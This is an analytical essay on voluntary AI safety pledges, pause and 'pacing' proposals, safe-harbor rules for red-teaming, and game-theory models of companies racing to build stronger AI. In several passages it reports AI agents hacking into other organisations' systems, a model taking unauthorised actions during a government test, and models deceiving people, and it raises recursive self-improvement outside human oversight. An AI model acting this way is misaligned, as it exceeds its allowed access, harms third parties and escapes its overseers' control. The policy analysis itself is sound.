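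In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing a model in good faith, provided the testers follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. These rules include protecting users' privacy and giving the company time to make repairs. More than 100 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

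A company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their prompts, and it has an interest in silencing critics. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet researchers in advance, and that suspended users should have a fair way to appeal.

Many software companies already offered legal protection to people who reported security holes. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice without having a security hole, so it was often unclear whether this protection covered research on other harms.

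The scores for the fourth commitment suggest that most companies had done little to meet it by the end of 2024. Eight scored zero. The average of 34 per cent implies that three companies met both indicators (offering rewards and including AI systems in their existing reward programmes) and five met one. Wang and colleagues note that this agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding that company policies on outside research were unclear and uneven. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both papers, so the two findings are not fully independent.

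In 2025 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, which would record the system involved, how to reproduce the problem and whom it could harm. They also wanted each company to accept reports on a wide range of flaws and protect the people who send them. They proposed a centre to pass reports to every developer affected.

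The centre would be useful because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Suppose a researcher reports such a trick to one company, which fixes the weakness. Four competitors with the same weakness will not hear about it unless the researcher contacts each of them or the first company warns them. A shared centre could alert all five on the same day.

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both published rules under which people could report security flaws without fear of a lawsuit, and had paid selected outsiders to look for ways past their safeguards against biological weapons. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other firms, published a standard promise of legal protection for good-faith AI research. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of organisations that have adopted it.

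Companies have been slower to offer researchers legal protection than rewards. What Ansari and colleagues call political fit explains this better than technical difficulty does, since legal protection requires almost no engineering. When a company offers a reward, it chooses the problem, often chooses the testers, and gets information it wants. A general promise not to punish researchers would also protect people who investigate things the company would rather they left alone.

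### The accord of September 2026

The second pledge followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other organisations' systems. On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls and audits that the companies agreed to establish:

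1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

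This resembles the "three lines of defence", which many banks use to separate the staff who take risks from those who check them. Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, had recommended it for AI companies in 2022, but it is so common in large companies that the drafters could easily have known it from their own businesses.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the main drafter of the 2026 pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) says the conversation was with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support for it. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that administration officials also helped shape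 the text.

The fourth layer improves on the 2023 pledge because it sends bad findings to people with power over the company, as nuclear inspectors did. But unlike nuclear operators, the companies face no insurer or regulator that can act on a bad report. The accord has no penalties, originally had no deadlines, and does not limit how fast companies develop stronger models. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

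Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 pledges but not the 2026 accord, although Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it.

### The December deadlines

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on the first dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines.

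| By the end of | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

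The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has named its auditor. But the companies could meet all five deadlines without making a model safer. The deadlines mostly concern what a company sets up, as did the early codes of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They remain voluntary, and none requires an auditor to finish its work. The companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

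The audit deadline probably requires the least change from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already announced that outside evaluators would work inside the companies. An announcement by Meta, Nvidia or xAI could be better evidence that the accord had an effect. Even then, an audit's value would depend largely on the auditor's skill, access and freedom to publish, which are already subjects of dispute over evaluators. A company could also satisfy the accord's wording by hiring an accounting firm to confirm that its procedures exist.

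### A standards body and the Paris Call

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement, an American-led standards body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes a CNN report that, by September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. CNN traced the talks to Hassabis's essay and reported that they had begun before that month's alarm over AI safety.

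The financial authority is a private organisation, but it has far more power than a voluntary club. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it. It draws on industry expertise to write rules that have legal force, inspects members, and can fine or expel them. A federal regulator oversees its work.

An AI body would need similar backing to stop a release. If companies set it up alone, a developer that failed a test could leave. Antitrust law might also prevent competitors from agreeing to keep a rival's product off the market, as it limited how far chemical companies could punish one another. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators alone cannot change companies' behaviour. In Bogen's view, they also need agreed measurements, ways to report failed checks to relevant outsiders, and a requirement that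 companies fix the faults.

Governments outside the United States also sought safety pledges. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The phrase "where appropriate" lets the companies decide when outside testing is needed, like the vague wording that reviewers had found in many frontier safety policies.

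OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Google and Meta signed only the White House accord. When several pledges overlap, a company can sign the one that suits it and still present itself as committed to safety.

### Whether pledges lead to law or replace it

Supporters of voluntary pledges see them as preparation for law. Companies can try out a practice and find its weaknesses before legislators make it compulsory, and those that sign will find it awkward to argue later that the practice is impossible. The 2023 commitments would lapse once regulations covered the same issues, so the companies at least acknowledged that such rules might come. The 2026 accord also states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both called the accord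 "a start".

Some laws did follow the earlier promises. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, which made part of the first two commitments compulsory. California's AI Transparency Act later did the same for much of the fifth. The pledge may not have caused the California law, since European legislators were working on similar rules, but it did make it harder for companies to call the idea unreasonable.

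The opposing argument, consistent with the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, is that a pledge can relieve pressure for a law at little cost to the companies. The cost is lowest when citizens cannot see what the companies have done. The accord came five weeks before congressional elections, when the administration was under growing pressure over AI safety.

The administration's own statements support this reading. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as the moment when industry self-regulation became Washington's formal response to a series of safety failures. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as evidence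 that the companies were already "accepting responsibility". However, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, so the administration had not ruled out further action.

Events after 2023 give some support to both sides. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the federal government went back to relying on promises. California, New York and the European Union passed binding rules, partly based on practices that companies had first adopted voluntarily. Pledges therefore seem to help legislators who already want to act and give those who don't a reason to wait.

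Support for laws that would make their promises compulsory is one sign of the companies' intentions. Two weeks before it signed the accord, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators. Such a law would also bind companies that had signed neither the accord nor the Paris Call.

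## Proposals to pause or slow AI development

Neither White House pledge limits how fast companies develop stronger models. People outside the companies asked for such a limit in March 2023, and the leading developers refused. By September 2026 the heads of several of those developers agreed that development should slow down, although they meant something much milder than a pause. A company can endorse a slowdown without committing to anything, whereas a promise sets a limit that outsiders can check. The company carries out a slowdown only when it delays work it would otherwise have done.

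### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI companies "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Work on existing products and smaller models could continue.

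The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development drew more than 1,100 signatures in its first week, and the total later passed 31,000. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, among the signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests that these companies would privately like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

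No leading developer paused. Six months later, Gizmodo (2023) found that companies had sped up, and described the pause as "more like a firing gun". By then, Musk had launched his own AI company. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, was putting his hopes in a British government summit, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). After a year, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the pause had not happened and concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside.

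### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The institute's next major appeal, on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The appeal eventually gathered more than 134,000 signatures.

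*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that, in a poll the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists consider it safe and controllable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense because it only required adequate safety measures first.

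The 2025 proposal conflicted with the companies' business even more than the 2023 one, because it could indefinitely prohibit the technology that several of them were trying to build, whereas a six-month pause would have delayed their next models. In the following months, Anthropic dropped its own promise to halt if its safeguards were not ready.

### From pausing to "pacing"

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic gave few details of the mechanism, but Scientific American's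 *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that all the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they were complying.

In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents hacked another company, and paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a British government test. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed this only in early September.

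The companies preferred the word "pacing", which is softer than "pause". A July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for tools that would help the world control the speed of development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories did not want a pause, only the option of slowing down later. By August all the frontier developers had settled on "pacing", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

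On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He accused the two companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

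Four days later Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI was speeding up AI research, and a more capable group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer brings in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
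2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step was a promise. Outside evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but they would make it possible to check a later promise about speed. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

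Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise about evaluators. He also welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) names Musk among the leaders who agreed that development should slow, but reports no specific commitment from him. Later that month, all three men's companies signed the White House accord.

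### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) contains Anthropic's first promise about the speed of AI development. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to set this waiting period at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency extend it.

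The six-week delay that Anthropic announced the same day applied to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Delaying pretraining is a bigger step than postponing the launch of a finished model, which is how some news reports described the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

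| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | Industry-wide limits on speed, backed by law | A slowdown, and federal safety standards |
| Promised | Embedded evaluators and a 14-day wait | Embedded evaluators |
| Carried out | A training pause of several weeks, then a delay in pretraining | A two-week pause in some training |

The 14-day wait may slow Anthropic's progress by much less than 14 days, since its researchers can keep using older models in the meantime. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calculated that if only six more generations of models remained before Anthropic lost control, the waits would delay that loss by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Other writers on AI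 risk disagree about whether a unilateral stop would help.

### Why a company may not slow down alone

A simple game shows what each side of this argument assumes. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

| A's choice | B's choice | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Slow | Race | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
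| Race | Slow | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Race | Race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Game 1 is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, which gives A 4 instead of 3 if B slows and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 by slowing. A promise to slow does not help, because each company gains by breaking it. A fine of 2 points for racing would change the outcome, because racing would then give A 2 instead of 3 if B slows and −1 instead of 0 if B races.

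In game 2, the companies fear a shared disaster more than they value beating each other, so A prefers to slow if it is sure that B will. If B slows with probability p, A's average payoff is 4p from slowing and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from racing. A should therefore slow when p is above one half. Here a believable promise or an inspector with good access may be enough to get A to slow, because either can raise A's confidence that B will.

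The institute's 2023 claim that the companies would like a pause if everyone joined describes game 2. Amodei's request for laws suggests he doubts promises alone would be enough. The game the companies are in depends partly on how likely their leaders think a catastrophe is, so an alarming incident could move them from game 1 to game 2.

### A model of three racing companies

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies a version of this problem. Gan models three companies from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research on stronger models. Five per cent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

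A catastrophe at one company destroys the future value of all three. Companies that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Safety knowledge builds up and makes later models less dangerous.

| Arrangement | Computing spent on stronger models | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
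|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to 0.06% | 35% at each rival | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| A common rule that delays them by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A voluntary pledge fails in the model because a company that speeds up gets all of the commercial benefit but bears only part of the added risk. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard, H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H. With N companies, each counts only V/N of that reduction. A company accepts the delay only if

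V/N ≥ r + κπ(N − 1)/N

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning (7.5 per cent a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). For three companies, the right-hand side is 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 per cent, and multiplying by three gives a hurdle for V of about 8.3 per cent a month.

A common rule slows all three companies together, so none gains or loses a head start, and all of the risk counts. The threshold for delay is then only 0.25 per cent. If the companies merely pledged to keep to the slow pace, each would gain by speeding up again, because another month of delay would be worth 0.25 per cent to the industry, far below the 8.3 per cent that a company acting for itself requires.

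The 75 per cent chance comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is a judgement rather than a measurement. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing on stronger models and chose κ to produce that result, so the model is not evidence that real companies race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is instead 25 per cent, a common rule still lowers it, to about 4 per cent, but the gain is much smaller.

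The companies in the model choose one research share and keep it. Real companies could watch each other and respond if one sped up, which might sustain a pledge that fails in the model. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals and benefits to customers, both of which would count against very long delays.

### Arguments against slowing

Amodei has argued that the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. In his view, researchers can use extra time well now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. Gan's model supports the general point, since without safety learning, companies would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require them to. But the signatories in 2023 also wanted time to set up regulators and auditors, and that work did not depend on stronger models.

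The most common objection to a pause is that China would catch up. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for that. Amodei accepts that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, but thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He also wants to keep restrictions on chip exports. These replies work for a delay shorter than the American lead. A pause of several years would need China's agreement, and Amodei considers an international speed limit harder to achieve than a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

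A pause or slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure many others. People who signed the 2025 statement reply that narrower, controllable tools could provide much of this benefit without superintelligence. If they are wrong, more people could die waiting for cures, so the case for a slowdown depends on how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

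A slowdown is also hard to check. The institute suggested measuring the computing power used in training, which inspectors could track through large data centres, but this would not reveal whether researchers were improving their methods in other ways. To confirm Anthropic's 14-day wait, an evaluator would need to see how staff use the new model every day. Embedded evaluators might manage this at Anthropic, but evaluators at OpenAI have narrower access. A government would find it much harder to inspect a laboratory in another country.

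### Why the leaders changed their position

The year's incidents and the speed of AI research best explain the timing. Two large public appeals had not persuaded the leading developers to slow down, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training soon after their own models broke into other systems. Amodei cited these developments as his reasons. However, Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism before the Hugging Face incident, so that incident cannot fully explain the timing.

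Outside advocates supplied many of the ideas. The 2023 letter called for independent audits and quoted OpenAI's suggestion that developers might one day agree to limit the growth of computing. Coxon's resignation probably made it harder for the companies to stay silent, but he was an insider until that week, and his warning drew on what he had seen as one.

Commercial interest helps explain the form of the proposals. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Limits on every company would help preserve Anthropic's lead, and Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the day it announced the November delay.

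Two facts fit this explanation less well. OpenAI, which was behind, also backed a slowdown and postponed its own share sale. And Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only afterwards, though a company that paused mainly for publicity would probably have announced it at once.

Dated internal records could show whether executives planned to slow down before the incidents, after them, or only once Coxon's posts had spread. Lobbying records would also help, because a company worried mainly about safety should support a binding 60-to-90-day wait even when it is behind, while one protecting a lead should lose interest once a rival overtakes it. An early test will come in January 2027, when Anthropic expects to start the delayed pretraining. If its security work is unfinished and a competitor has just released a stronger model, commercial interest would be a poor explanation for waiting longer.
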